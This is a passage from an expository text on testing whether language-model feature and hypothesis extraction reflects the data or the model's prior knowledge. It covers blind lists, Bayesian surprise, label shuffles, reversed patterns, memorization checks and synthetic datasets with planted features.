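Each possible value becomes a small bell curve of width σ, and Z makes the area between −1 and 1 equal to 1. The researchers set σ to 0.4 because that width best fit 300 held-out correlations. The surprise of an observed correlation r is −log f(r), which is high when f(r) is low.

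In the foundation's data, funding has a correlation of 0.30 with describing a failure and 0.20 with giving measurable outcomes. If the model puts all its probability on −0.3 for describing a failure and on 0.3 for measurable outcomes, the surprise is 1.09 for the first and −0.01 for the second. Surprise can be negative because f is a density and can exceed 1. A flat curve, which favors no correlation over any other, would give a surprise of 0.69 for both.

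For 2,096 pairs of real variables, the most likely value on the curve had the right sign 78.8% of the time and missed the true correlation by an average of 0.26. The curve's 95% intervals contained the true value 89.2% of the time. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for its best guess and standard deviation, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 49.1% of the time. The model gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs, and for 46 of 50 pairs of variables named with random strings. An analyst who relies on a model's stated uncertainty will therefore find far too many results surprising.

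The researchers also tried the method on correlations from Chicago's public data. They mixed 15 that experts had marked as worth studying with 100 drawn at random, and ranked all 115 by how surprising they were. Eight of the top ten were the experts' choices, whereas ranking by the size of the correlation put none of the experts' choices in the top 15. The largest correlations tended to be trivial, such as those between the same quantity in two years. The test had only 15 targets, though, and four of them concerned one idea, that bike-share stations are more common in wealthy areas.

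A model could make such predictions by recalling correlations from its training data or by reasoning from the descriptions. To tell these apart, Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 pairs for which GPT-4o had predicted the right sign. For each pair, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new background that would plausibly reverse the relationship, and they checked that none of these texts stated the answer. GPT-4o predicted the reversed sign for 80 of the 84 pairs (95.2%), so it wasn't just repeating memorized correlations.

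This looks much better than the near-chance results that Yamin and colleagues got when a prompt contradicted common knowledge. But here the new background gave the model a reason for the reversal that it could use directly, whereas a proposer would have to infer the reversal from many examples. If a few sentences of background can reverse a model's prior, then a blind list made with a different task description may measure a different prior.

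### Searching for what the model did not expect

An analyst who can measure a model's expectations can look for results that contradict them. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues built a system that uses this idea to decide what to investigate. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, other copies of the model write and run code to test it, and the result determines where the system searches next.

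The system first asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result. If the model answers yes k times, its prior belief is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability:

prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

It then shows the model the result and asks n more times. With k′ yes answers this time,

posterior = Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + 2n − k − k′)

Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

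surprise = KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The system counts a finding as surprising only if the model's average belief also crosses 0.5, so that its rating of the hypothesis changes from probably false to probably true, or the reverse.

Suppose the hypothesis is that applications describing an earlier failure win funding more often. The model answers yes 6 times out of 30 before it is given the result and 28 times out of 30 afterwards. Its average belief rises from 7/32 (0.22) to 35/62 (0.56), and the surprise is about 8.3. For a hypothesis about measurable outcomes, it might answer yes 27 times before and 30 times after. The average belief rises from 0.88 to 0.94 without crossing 0.5, so the finding doesn't count as surprising.

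Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, the system found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering also found 67% of its findings surprising. That share was 11% when the system searched for hypotheses the model rated as surprising when asked directly, and 15% when it searched for those the model rated as interesting. An analyst who wants unexpected features should therefore measure the model's belief in each hypothesis before and after testing it, rather than ask the model for "interesting" ones.

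Several surprising findings may reflect the same discovery. If the foundation learns that admitting a failure goes with funding, it shouldn't be surprised that explaining a change of plan does too, but using the same model prior each time would count both findings as surprising. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected for this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before eliciting its prior, which reduced the number of surprising findings by about 37%. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings already gave useful evidence for 25% to 30% of the supposed surprises they reviewed.

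Rewarding the system for finding the corrected kind of surprise didn't help by itself. The system found about 31% more of it in total when it also skipped hypotheses that earlier findings already made likely or unlikely, and chose ones unlike those it had tested.

Selecting the findings that surprise the model also tends to select more false ones. Suppose the foundation tests 100 hypotheses that the model expected, of which 50 are true, and 100 that it didn't, of which 5 are true. The test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. About 94% of the expected hypotheses that pass will be true (40 of 42.5), compared with about 46% of the unexpected ones (4 of 8.75). The foundation most wants the unexpected findings, but they need a stricter test or a check against a second set of applications. The language model can also add errors. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues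 warn that theirs sometimes introduced attributes that weren't in the dataset.

### When the prior is worth using

That arithmetic also supports using the prior, because expected hypotheses are more often true if the model's knowledge of the domain is sound. That knowledge can help a model correct for a misleading chart. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested models on charts with faults such as upside-down axes. They chose 22 questions about real events that a model might answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% right with the chart and 50% right without it. Guessing among the three or four choices would get between 25% and 33% right.

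The 77% score would look like evidence of good chart reading if nobody had run the test without charts. But what the model had already learned also protected it from misleading charts, since someone who knows roughly how an epidemic developed is harder to fool with an inverted axis. The researchers caution that this protection will often be missing in practice, because people usually ask about data too recent for the model to have learned. The foundation's applications are private as well as recent, so the model can have learned what applications are generally like but not what sets these apart.

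*GenZ* (2025) describes a similar limit for features. Asking a model to propose features from its understanding of a domain works well when the task resembles what it saw in training. For other tasks, the paper proposes having a statistical model split the items into groups and then asking the language model how the groups differ, much as HypotheSAEs does with its units.

The strongest case for priors comes from using them to suggest hypotheses, then using the data to choose among them. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026), a language model proposes types of equation that might describe an unknown system. A numerical program then fits each one, weighs it by how well it explains the measurements, and chooses the next experiment. On four benchmarks, this method predicted new results better than a language model that read the measurements and predicted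 them itself, and it found the exact equation more often.

*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar division of labor for prediction from tables. Its method derives expectations from a language model's token probabilities and gives them to a statistical model as a starting point that can be revised using the data. This beat a neutral starting point on 12 of 15 tasks. It also did better on 11 of 15 datasets than using expectations the language model stated when asked, because the stated expectations tended to be overconfident and therefore harder to correct with data. Having the language model predict outcomes directly did worse than the method on 13 of 15.

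The foundation could use its blind list similarly, because the model wrote the list without access to the applications, so its hypotheses were fixed in advance. Suppose the foundation wants at most a 5% chance of any false pass. It assigns half of that to five blind features, which gives each a threshold of 0.005, and half to 500 features from the applications, which gives each a threshold of 0.00005. On the held-out half, measurable outcomes (p ≈ 0.0045) and describing a failure (p ≈ 0.00002) would both pass. With a single threshold of about 0.0001 for all 505 features, measurable outcomes would fail.

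This works only if the foundation commits to the five features and the split before it looks at the held-out results. It also needs the 500 other candidates, because the blind features alone would not have led it to the failed projects. If it tells applicants what distinguished this year's winners, it should say that it expected measurable outcomes to matter and found that they did, but that it learned about the failed projects from the applications.

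## Altering the data to see whether the features follow

A blind list shows what a model names when it has no data. An analyst can also leave the data in the prompt, change one thing about them, and check whether the listed features change to match. Researchers call a change that removes something an ablation. The table lists six alterations, roughly in order of how hard each makes it for a model to answer from its prior alone.

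| Alteration | What stays the same | What a faithful extraction should do | Needs an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the domain description | Items, column names, outcomes | Report much the same features | No |
| Hide or rename the columns | Values and outcomes | Report the same patterns in the values | No |
| Shuffle the outcome labels | Items and the size of each group | Drop the features that depended on the outcome | Yes |
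| Split one group at random and ask for differences | Items | Find no difference that recurs | No |
| Put another domain's items under the description | Description and request | Report features of the new items | No |
| Reverse a known pattern | As much of the rest as possible | Report the opposite pattern | Usually |

The last row includes the word "usually" because an analyst can reverse a relationship only if the dataset records both parts of it, such as each application's content and its result. If the items are unlabelled, the analyst can still reverse how common a feature is, for example by deleting the budget from most of the applications that have one.

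### Taking away the description and the column names

Removing the description is the easiest alteration and the least informative. If the foundation deletes the sentence "These are applications to a charitable foundation" and the model's reports of clear budgets fall from 48 of 50 runs to 20, the sentence was producing many of them. If nothing changes, the foundation has learned little, because the first application probably begins "We are applying for a grant", from which the model can infer the same thing.

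Tests that alter column names are harder to interpret, because the names carry real information as well as assumptions. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify rows from six fairly new datasets with no labelled examples, first with the feature names and task description and then without them. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, by about 20 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 89% to 34% on a brain tumor dataset, but only from 34.5% to 31.5% on a rice farming dataset. These drops don't show that the models ignored the values, because without names or examples a model can't know what a 3 in the seventh column means. The researchers also caution that masking removes meaning and so can't settle whether a model had memorized the data.

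A drop in score after renaming can also come from the new names themselves. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) re-examines the published test of feature names for *TabLLM*, an earlier method that has a language model classify table rows written out as text. On a dataset of credit applicants, the original names scored 0.09 higher than altered ones but 0.13 lower than the values alone, so the first difference does not by itself show that the original names helped. The values-only prompt also lacked the surrounding template, so the paper recommends a cleaner reference with the same layout and neutral identifiers such as feature_001. Ma and colleagues used a similar reference in their tests of numerical prediction and found that names borrowed from an unrelated domain gave slightly worse results than no names (a change of −0.063 in median R²).

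An analyst should therefore compare versions of the dataset with the original names, neutral codes and misleading names. If the model reports a feature only with the original names, its report depends on those names. If it reports the feature with the original names and the codes but not with the misleading names, the feature may be real, and the misleading names may have led the model to miss it.

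Renaming in stages shows which part of the context matters. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gave models the full chemical names and descriptions, then the descriptions with generic labels in place of the names, then only codes. The first two versions often gave similar results, so the models were mostly reasoning from the descriptions rather than from recognized names. In one exception, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids when the protein's name, TrpB, was visible, although these did worse than average.

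The more an extraction relied on the data, the less accuracy it should lose under neutral codes. In causal discovery, where the task is to work out which variables influence which, *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced the variable names in three standard test networks with animals, colors or atoms. MosaCD, which combines a language model with statistical tests, could still use the tests when the names no longer helped. Its F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on the smallest network, about the same as purely statistical methods. The F1 of another method, Causal Disco, fell from 0.92 to 0.25 on the largest network.

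The foundation can rename its fields without losing much meaning. If it changes "outcome_metrics" to "field_07", the model can still read in that field that 120 children will learn to swim by June. If the model's list of features changes a lot after this edit, the list was coming from the headings.

### Shuffling the outcome labels

To run a shuffle test, the foundation leaves its 400 applications unchanged, and deals out the 200 "funded" and 200 "declined" labels again at random. It runs the whole extraction once with the real labels and once with each of 19 shuffles. For a feature that the model named with the real labels,

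p = (shuffles in which the model named it + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

For each feature, p is the share of the 20 labellings (the real one and 19 shuffles) for which the model named that feature. The model named "states a clear budget" with the real labels and in 12 of the shuffles, so p = 13/20 = 0.65. It named "describes an earlier project that failed" only with the real labels, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If the labels had nothing to do with the applications, the real labelling would be just another shuffle, and a feature on only one of the 20 lists would be equally likely to be on any of them.

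A p-value of 0.65 means only that the model's naming the feature is no evidence that it is related to funding. The feature may still be related, as with a low ratio in the comparison with blind lists. Shuffling the labels in the annotator's finished table of marks is a different test, and it takes much less work because it needs no new extraction. It checks whether the feature is related to funding, much like the earlier test on held-out applications, but it can't show why the model named it.

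Shuffling the labels also catches an error that a blind list misses. Suppose the model mentions school gardens whenever it reads the applications, because they are striking. They won't be on any blind list, so they will correctly appear to have come from the data. But the model will also name them when the labels are shuffled, which shows that it was reporting a striking detail rather than one associated with funding.

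The p-values can mislead when the foundation calculates them for features taken from a list it has just seen. If every list, real or shuffled, contains two features that appear on no other list, the real list will have two features with p = 0.05 even if the labels are meaningless. One remedy is to count the features unique to each of the 20 lists, one real and 19 shuffled. If the real list has six and no shuffled list has more than two, p is 0.05 for the list as a whole. Another remedy is to run the extraction several times for each labelling and compare how often each feature appears. More shuffles would also help, because 19 cannot give a p-value below 0.05. To test 20 features at the corrected threshold of 0.0025, the foundation would need 399 shuffles, or 400 full extractions including the one with the real labels.

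Corpus linguists use the same test, without a language model, for keywords, the words that are unusually common in one collection of texts compared with another. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023), which builds on a suggestion Gries made in 2006, compares 919 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from 2001 to 2010 with 925 from the decade before. About 40% of the 193,170 different words were significantly more common in one decade according to the usual test (p < 0.05). Mildenberger then shuffled the labels of the 1,844 transcripts 100 times, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. About 5% of the words should have passed the usual test each time, but on most shuffles many more did.

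Collections grow by whole documents, but the usual test assumes they grow one word at a time. A name like Simon may occur many times in one debate and never in the others, so moving a single transcript can greatly change the name's count. When Mildenberger judged each word against its own counts in the shuffled collections, most shuffles no longer produced too many false keywords.

The foundation should likewise shuffle the largest unit that belongs together, so if some charities sent several applications, each charity's applications should move together. It can also shuffle within groups, as Mildenberger suggests for collections that mix tweets with newspaper articles. In the example where the foundation favors health over the arts, it would randomly assign 150 funded labels among the 200 health applications and 50 among the 200 arts applications. Features that only indicate the field would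 then appear as often with shuffled labels as with real ones.

Experiments that shuffle outcomes for a language model have given conflicting results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) asked models to find the few genes that have a large effect when switched off in cells. The models chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and after each round they received either the true results or results randomly reassigned among the genes. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 such genes with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. On one dataset it found about 79 either way, compared with about 33 for random choice, so its advantage came almost entirely from prior knowledge of the genes rather than from the experiments. Small open models also did no better with true results than with shuffled ones.

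*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) revisited this with newer models and a new benchmark, and removing the results of earlier rounds lowered the performance of every model it tested. This is good evidence that current models use feedback. But the paper didn't shuffle the results, which can affect a model differently from removing them. A model can tell when results are missing, but it may follow false leads when they are shuffled. The earlier finding is still a useful warning, because Claude's scores looked impressive until someone tested it with shuffled results.

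### Asking for differences that do not exist

The foundation can also split the 200 declined applications at random into groups A and B and ask the model how the groups differ. Any differences are due to chance. This test works for any collection, even one without outcomes. It also avoids a problem with shuffled labels, because "group A" doesn't suggest better applications the way "funded" does.

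A faithful model may still report differences between the groups. If half of all applications give measurable outcomes and the model reads five from each group, the number that do will differ by at least two between the samples about 34% of the time. A model that reports this difference has read its sample correctly. But the reported differences should change from one split to the next, and each feature should be attributed to A about as often as to B. If the model says in nine splits out of ten that group A has clearer budgets, something other than the applications is producing that answer, perhaps the order of the groups in the prompt. The prompt should also allow "no consistent difference" as an answer, because a request for five differences practically forces the model to invent them.

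Random splits can measure the error rate of the whole process, including the annotator and the statistical test. Suppose the foundation's procedure reports ten features that separate funded from declined applications, and an average of six that separate two random groups of the same size. As many as six of the ten could be spurious, even if each passed its own test.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) applied this idea to POPPER, a system in which a language model designs and runs tests of a hypothesis. The researchers permuted each column of a dataset separately, which keeps the column's values but destroys its relationships with other columns. Any hypothesis about a relationship that POPPER accepted on such data was a false acceptance, and the system was meant to keep these below 10%. Because someone else supplies POPPER's hypotheses, the test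 measures how strictly it checks them, not where they came from. An analyst could test both by running a feature extraction on the same kind of data.

Replacing the items is a cruder test. The foundation keeps its description of grant applications but follows it with 400 letters to a local newspaper. A faithful extraction would list complaints about parking, or point out that these are not grant applications. If the model lists clear budgets and local partners, it is hardly using the items. Most current models would probably pass this test, so a closer substitute is more informative. If the foundation instead keeps the description and substitutes applications for scientific research grants, "reports preliminary results" should appear on the list and "names local partners" should mostly disappear.

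### DiscoPER and the reversed ecology dataset

Reversing a known pattern is the hardest of these tests for a model that relies on its prior, because the familiar answer is now wrong. The fullest example comes from Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*. Their system, DiscoPER, looks for patterns in a dataset without being given a research question. It repeats three steps:

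- **Propose.** A language model receives the column names, summary statistics, some sample rows and any images. It writes a hypothesis together with computer code that would test it.
- **Test.** The system runs the code on a training part of the data and then on a held-out part. It may rework the code on the training part, but it gets only one run on the held-out part.
- **Reflect.** After every five hypotheses, a second model reads all those accepted and rejected so far and advises on what to try next. In one run it noticed that the hemisphere affected every seasonal pattern, and recommended separating north from south before testing any more of them.

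DiscoPER accepts a hypothesis only if the effect size is at least 0.2 and the p-value is at most 0.05 on both the training and held-out data. The held-out effect must also be at least 60% of the training effect. The single run on the held-out data matters most, because the system can rewrite its code until a hypothesis passes on the training data. Across 100 hypotheses, a few false ones could still pass by chance.

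The researchers tested DiscoPER on 800 wildlife records of eight species from iNaturalist, a website where the public uploads sightings. They checked whether it could find nine patterns from published ecology that were also present in these records, such as monarch butterflies moving north between March and August. In runs of 100 hypotheses, it found 8 of the 9, and 72.7% of its hypotheses passed the tests. Without the reflection step, it found 7. On a larger set of 50,000 records, it found 8 of 12 patterns with reflection and 6 without.

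The choice of language model mattered much more. The 8 of 9 came from Claude Sonnet, whose version the paper gives as both 4.5 and 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 found 4, GPT-5.4 found 3, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no access to the images, found 2. The scoring was fairly generous, since a language model judged the matches and a partial match counted as a discovery.

One comparison works as a test of the domain description. The researchers ran two versions without reflection that were identical except that one received a task description and a summary of the dataset. That version found 3 of the 9 patterns, and the other found 7. The paper describes the extra information inconsistently, as nine specific questions in one place and a general description in another, but either way, the version given more guidance found fewer patterns.

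A recall of 8 out of 9 doesn't establish where the hypotheses came from. The nine patterns are in the scientific literature, so a model could have known that fungi fruit in autumn and written code to confirm it. There is a hint of this in another experiment. When the researchers gave the system a few facts to treat as known, including the one about fungi, the share of hypotheses that passed fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, perhaps because some of the easiest successes had been things the model already knew.

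Zhao and colleagues therefore built a reversed dataset. They changed dates, places and other details in the table but left the photographs unchanged.

| Real pattern | Pattern in the altered data | How the researchers altered the records |
|---|---|---|
| Birds move north in spring | No seasonal movement | Placed each bird near its species' average latitude in every month |
| Fungi peak in autumn | Fungi peak in spring | Moved 70% of fungal records to March, April or May |
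| More species near the equator | Fewer species near the equator | Deleted 60% of records within 30 degrees of it |
| Large mammals range widely | Mammals range narrowly, insects widely | Redrew the latitudes of both |
| Plants peak in spring and summer | Plants peak in winter | Moved 65% of plant records to November through February |

They then checked that the changes had worked. In the altered table, 77% of fungal records fell in spring, and the correlation between a bird's latitude and the month was 0.02. (The bird pattern is strictly a removal, not a reversal.)

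Many of DiscoPER's proposals about these data came from the model's own knowledge, including that fungi peak in autumn. The share of such proposals grew over the 50 rounds, and it was smaller with the reflection step than without it. The tests rejected most proposals. According to the researchers, those that passed followed the altered patterns.

The growing share rests on a weak measure. The researchers counted a proposal as based on the data if the model had called a tool to inspect the dataset while writing it. But a model can inspect a table and then propose what it already believed. It can also use the data without calling a tool, because the prompt contains summary statistics and sample rows. A better measure would count how many proposals about fungi name spring and how many name autumn, for both the altered and the original dataset. If the model names autumn equally often for both,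 it isn't following the records.

The rejections show that DiscoPER's testing works, but not that its proposals follow the data. Any competent test would reject an autumn peak in these records, even if the proposer had never looked at them. The system as a whole does depend on the data, because it wouldn't have reported the autumn peak, guessed or not, if the records had shown something else. But testing can't add features the proposer leaves out, so the foundation should look at both the proposals and the surviving features from the reversed data.

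The test should also reverse more than one pattern, because an extraction that follows one reversal may not follow another. Across the physical formulas that Ma and colleagues used, the weight of the prior varied greatly. For a formula about soil strength, the models kept to the roles that the names implied even when all five examples contradicted them (a weight of 1.00). For a formula about bending beams, the weight was only 0.17.

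### When the model has memorized the dataset

A model's training data may include information about the particular dataset, in addition to its domain. Many tables that researchers use for testing have been public for decades, with published analyses of their contents. A model that reports that women on the *Titanic* were more likely to survive may be repeating one of the many tutorials on that dataset.

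*Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tests for this by changing how a table looks without changing the problem. It presents the data as in the original file, then with small changes to individual digits, then with reworded names and categories ("BMI" became "Body mass index"), and finally with all numbers rescaled. A model that can solve the problem itself should cope with all four versions, while one that has memorized the file should do best on the original.

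Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, turned this into a multiple-choice test. The model must either choose the right values from five options for a row with about a fifth of its columns hidden, or pick the one real row out of five. The researchers favored rows with unusual combinations of values because these are harder to guess. They compared the real table with three altered versions. The first redraws each column separately, which keeps the column's typical values but not the combinations found in the real rows. The second replaces names and categories with codes. The third replaces each value with another from the same column, following a fixed rule.

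Most of the models did significantly better than random guessing on the real tables of four of the eight public datasets: the *Titanic* passengers, the Adult census data, a set of credit card clients and the iris flowers. For the *Titanic*, accuracy stayed fairly high when the researchers redrew the columns, so part of the advantage came from a general sense of what the values look like. Accuracy fell substantially when the table used codes or swapped values. This drop is better evidence of contamination than beating random guesses, which a model could do by guessing a passenger's age or fare sensibly. The method can show that a model knows a dataset, but it can't show that a model doesn't. The researchers found no sign that the models knew a mushroom dataset from 1981, though it has been public for decades.

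Older tests, which check whether a model can reproduce rows word for word, missed most of these signs of knowledge. On the Adult data, no model reproduced any of the 250 rows it was asked for. The signs also tended to be stronger in larger models, which analysts would most like to use.

Renaming the columns of a well-known table may also hide very little from a model that has memorized it. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) gave the variables in networks obscure names and had Claude examine the networks. Claude still recognized several well-known networks, partly from the number and types of variables, and for some it matched the obscure names to the originals.

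In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model read the numbers inside a small image classifier and tried to identify what it had been trained to recognize. The model correctly named CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, and all ten of its categories. When the researchers scrambled the numbers, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, the model still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, but its stated confidence dropped to 45%. When they reordered the ten outputs, the model no longer matched them to the right categories, so it had been relying on the familiar order. Given a classifier trained on a less familiar set of handwritten Japanese characters, it mistook the strokes for digits and got none of the ten categories right. The researchers ran each alteration only once, but the drop in confidence is a reason to record how sure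 a model is of each feature as well as whether the model names it.

The effect also appears in feature engineering, where a model invents new columns to improve predictions from a table. *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025) found that a simple method of this kind helped more on datasets already familiar to the model. But memory doesn't explain all of the gains. *LLM-FE* (2025), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to propose columns and kept revising them according to how well they predicted, reported modest but consistent gains on datasets known to be absent from the model's training. As with the methods for choosing among features, testing proposals against the data reduced the dependence on the model's prior training.

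Memorization is a risk when the foundation picks a method, because a demonstration on a famous dataset may show how well the model remembers that dataset. The risk doesn't extend to the foundation's applications, because they are private.

### Are altered data a fair test?

Altered data can be unnatural, and a model may react to that instead of to the pattern. In the reversed ecology dataset, a record might be dated April while its photograph shows a mushroom among fallen leaves. An ecologist would suspect the dates. A model that hesitates to report a spring peak may also be reasoning well, and it would be unfair to count its hesitation as prior contamination.

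The objection applies mostly when the list stays the same, since a list that follows the altered data shows that their strangeness did not stop the model from reading them. When the list stays the same, the model may have ignored the data, or it may have noticed the changes and discounted them. Asking the model to report what the records contain, and to list possible errors separately, helps distinguish these two cases. A faithful answer might be "Fungi peak in spring in these records, which is unusual and may be a dating error."

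A successful result can also overstate how faithful the extraction usually is, because a model that detects something odd in the altered data may attend to the data more closely than it normally would.

The best reply is to choose alterations that leave every item genuine. Shuffled labels and random splits already do this. A reversal can too, if the foundation selects applications instead of editing them. Measurable outcomes appear in 130 of the 200 funded applications and 90 of the 200 declined ones. Suppose the foundation sets aside 73 of the funded applications that give measurable outcomes and 62 of the declined ones that don't. Of the 127 funded applications that remain, 57 give measurable outcomes (45%), compared with 90 of the 138 declined ones (65%). The pattern is now reversed, with a validity of −0.20, and the model sees only real applications with their real results. The selection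 may also change the pattern for other features that correlate with measurable outcomes, so the foundation should check the rest of its table for changes.

Some reversals do require editing, such as removing budgets from the text. The foundation can then edit a second copy in the expected direction by adding budgets to the applications that lack them. Both copies contain edited text, so a difference between their feature lists is more likely to come from the budgets than from the editing. The foundation can also ask a person or another model to pick out the edited applications. If the guesses are no better than chance, the model running the extraction probably didn't detect the edits either.

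## Datasets with planted features

An analyst who alters a dataset controls one or two of its patterns but doesn't know what other features it contains. If the foundation reverses the pattern for measurable outcomes and the model reports the reversal, the foundation still can't tell how many other features the model missed. To count the missed features, the foundation needs a dataset in which it already knows every feature the model should find, and building the dataset itself is the surest way to get one.

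### Building the dataset

The builder starts with a table in which each row is an item to be written, each column is a feature, and each cell records whether, or to what degree, the item will have that feature. In a table for 400 synthetic grant applications, one row might specify a clear budget, no local partner and an earlier project that failed.

The columns should be nearly independent. Suppose clear budgets and local partners have a correlation of 0.5 in the table. If a model reports only clear budgets and scores them perfectly, its scores will also correlate at 0.5 with local partners, and an evaluation based on correlation may count both features as found.

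Features assigned at random are usually still slightly correlated. Arnaudo and colleagues planted 18 features in their 200 cover letters. In 184 of the letters, they made every level of each feature equally common. With that many letters and features, the largest correlation between two features would be about 0.2 by chance. The researchers therefore generated 256 versions of the table of feature values and kept the one whose largest correlation was smallest, just under 0.15. They gave the other 16 letters deliberately lopsided profiles, such as a prestigious background with little substance.

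One design choice also made some features depend on each other. Every letter mentions exactly two of four extras (side projects, open-source work, security certificates and hacking competitions), so that no letter looks richer than another. But a letter that mentions one extra is less likely to mention any other, so the presence of any two has a correlation of −1/3. Drawing each extra independently would avoid this, but some letters would then contain all four extras and others none.

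The next step is to write items that carry the features. A language model that writes freely from a row will add details nobody asked for, so Arnaudo and colleagues assembled each letter from one of ten templates with slots and stock sentences. A letter showing only two of the six job skills got four filler sentences about motivation, which kept its length about the same. The researchers also wrote "Doctoral degree" instead of "PhD", because the abbreviation would have made the letters of better-educated applicants shorter, and a judge that reacted to length could then have seemed to detect education.

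The dataset also needs distractors, which are irrelevant features that the model might wrongly report. The cover letters contain 0, 5 or 12 spelling mistakes, which the researchers treated as irrelevant to the job. A distractor that correlates with a real cause is harder to reject. In the foundation's test set, for example, funding might depend on whether applicants describe a failed project, and those who do might usually attach a letter from a former partner. The letter would then predict funding even though it isn't part of the rule that decides funding.

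The most useful distractor for detecting prior contamination may be a feature that the builder leaves out of the dataset. If none of the 400 synthetic applications names a local partner but the model still reports "names local partners", the feature can't have come from a partner in the data. A score that counts only recovered features would not penalize this mistake.

### Scoring the reported features

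The model won't use the builder's wording, so someone has to decide which reported features match which planted ones. Arnaudo and colleagues matched them by meaning. They turned every description into an embedding and paired each planted feature with a different reported one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. A pair counted as a match only if its descriptions were more similar than those of 95% of the pairs this procedure had rejected.

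To match features by correlation, the researchers have a model score every letter on each reported feature. They count a reported feature as tracking a planted one if the two correlate above 0.4 or below −0.4. When they shuffled the letters, correlations reached only about 0.15.

An analyst needs a reported feature to match the planted one in both meaning and scores. A reported feature called "academic background" matches the planted education level in meaning, but it is useless if its scores are nearly random. The scores for a feature called "polish" might track education level because of a coincidence in the letters, but the name would mislead anyone who relied on it.

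Some reported features blur several planted ones together. To detect these, the researchers calculated what share of a reported feature's squared correlations belongs to its best match:

π = (largest r²) / (sum of r² over all planted features)

They called the feature attributable if it tracked a planted feature and π was above one half. Suppose "seniority" correlates at 0.5 with both years of experience and the number of products launched, and at 0.2 with employer prestige. Its π is 0.25 / 0.54, or 0.46. It tracks both experience and launches, so neither counts as missed, but it isn't attributable to either.

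Leakage measures how much one feature's scores reflect other features. For each planted feature, it is the average absolute correlation with all attributable features except the one that tracks it best. Leakage can't be expected to reach zero, because with 200 letters even unrelated scores would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.06.

### The cover letters

Sixteen of the 18 planted features were recovery targets. The other two were the spelling mistakes and the total number of job skills, which is the sum of six of the other features. For direct prompting, GPT-5.4 read the advertisement and all 200 letters, listed the features that distinguished the letters and wrote a scoring guide. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini then scored each letter. It also made the comparisons in the pairwise method.

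| Method | Cost | Targets tracked, of 16 | Attributable features | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | $3.45 | 16 | 16 of 21 | 0.090 |
| Direct prompting | $0.26 | 13 | 13 of 21 | 0.109 |
| Direct prompting, averaged scores | $3.42 | 13 | 14 of 21 | 0.118 |
| Batches of 40 letters | $2.35 | 12 | 11 of 23 | 0.110 |
| Batches of 40, averaged scores | $3.27 | 12 | 11 of 23 | 0.113 |

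Direct prompting cost far less, so the researchers also tested whether spending more on it would close the gap. They scored every letter 20 times with slightly different prompts and averaged the results. The scores became more accurate, but the same three targets were still missing because GPT-5.4 had never listed them in a usable form.

If the length of the input had been the only problem, GPT-5.4 should have done better when it read 40 letters at a time. It read 27 such samples and tracked 12 targets, one fewer than when it read everything at once. This result is inconclusive because a second call merged the 27 lists and may have lost features that had already been found, and because 40 letters are still a lot to read compared with two.

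The result also doesn't show that the model's prior caused the omissions. All the methods were given the job advertisement, which mentions or implies ten of the 16 targets, including education, experience and Python. The six it leaves out are the prestige of the school, the prestige of the employer and the four extras. The prior would be a plausible explanation if direct prompting missed three of these six, but a poor one if it missed three of the other ten. A data-blind list made from the advertisement would have helped test this explanation, but none of the methods compared was data-blind.

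The planted features also tested the pairwise method's reliability filter, which reduced the 32 features from the comparisons to 21 and kept all 16 targets. It removed "narrative framing and tone", for example, which the judge cited often but without consistently preferring the same letters. All these figures come from a single run on one set of letters, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact counts.

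### HypoBench and its reversed rules

Unlike the cover letters, the datasets in HypoBench have an outcome. Liu and colleagues plant both the features and the rule that connects them to it. Most of the benchmark's 194 datasets are variants of five synthetic tasks, such as predicting someone's vote from a tweet or a student's admission from a profile. The rest come from seven real tasks.

In the synthetic tasks, the model must infer the variables from text. For example, it gets a tweet whose author complains about a Supreme Court decision and mentions tax cuts in passing, and it must work out that these are things to count without being given a column called "opposes corporate tax cuts". How much the model has to infer varies a lot. In the admission task, the text is little more than a list of grades, publications and activities, so the model hardly has to discover any variables. Hiding the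 features in more natural text lowered the scores of all four models tested.

The main score is the hypothesis discovery rate:

HDR = FDR × RC

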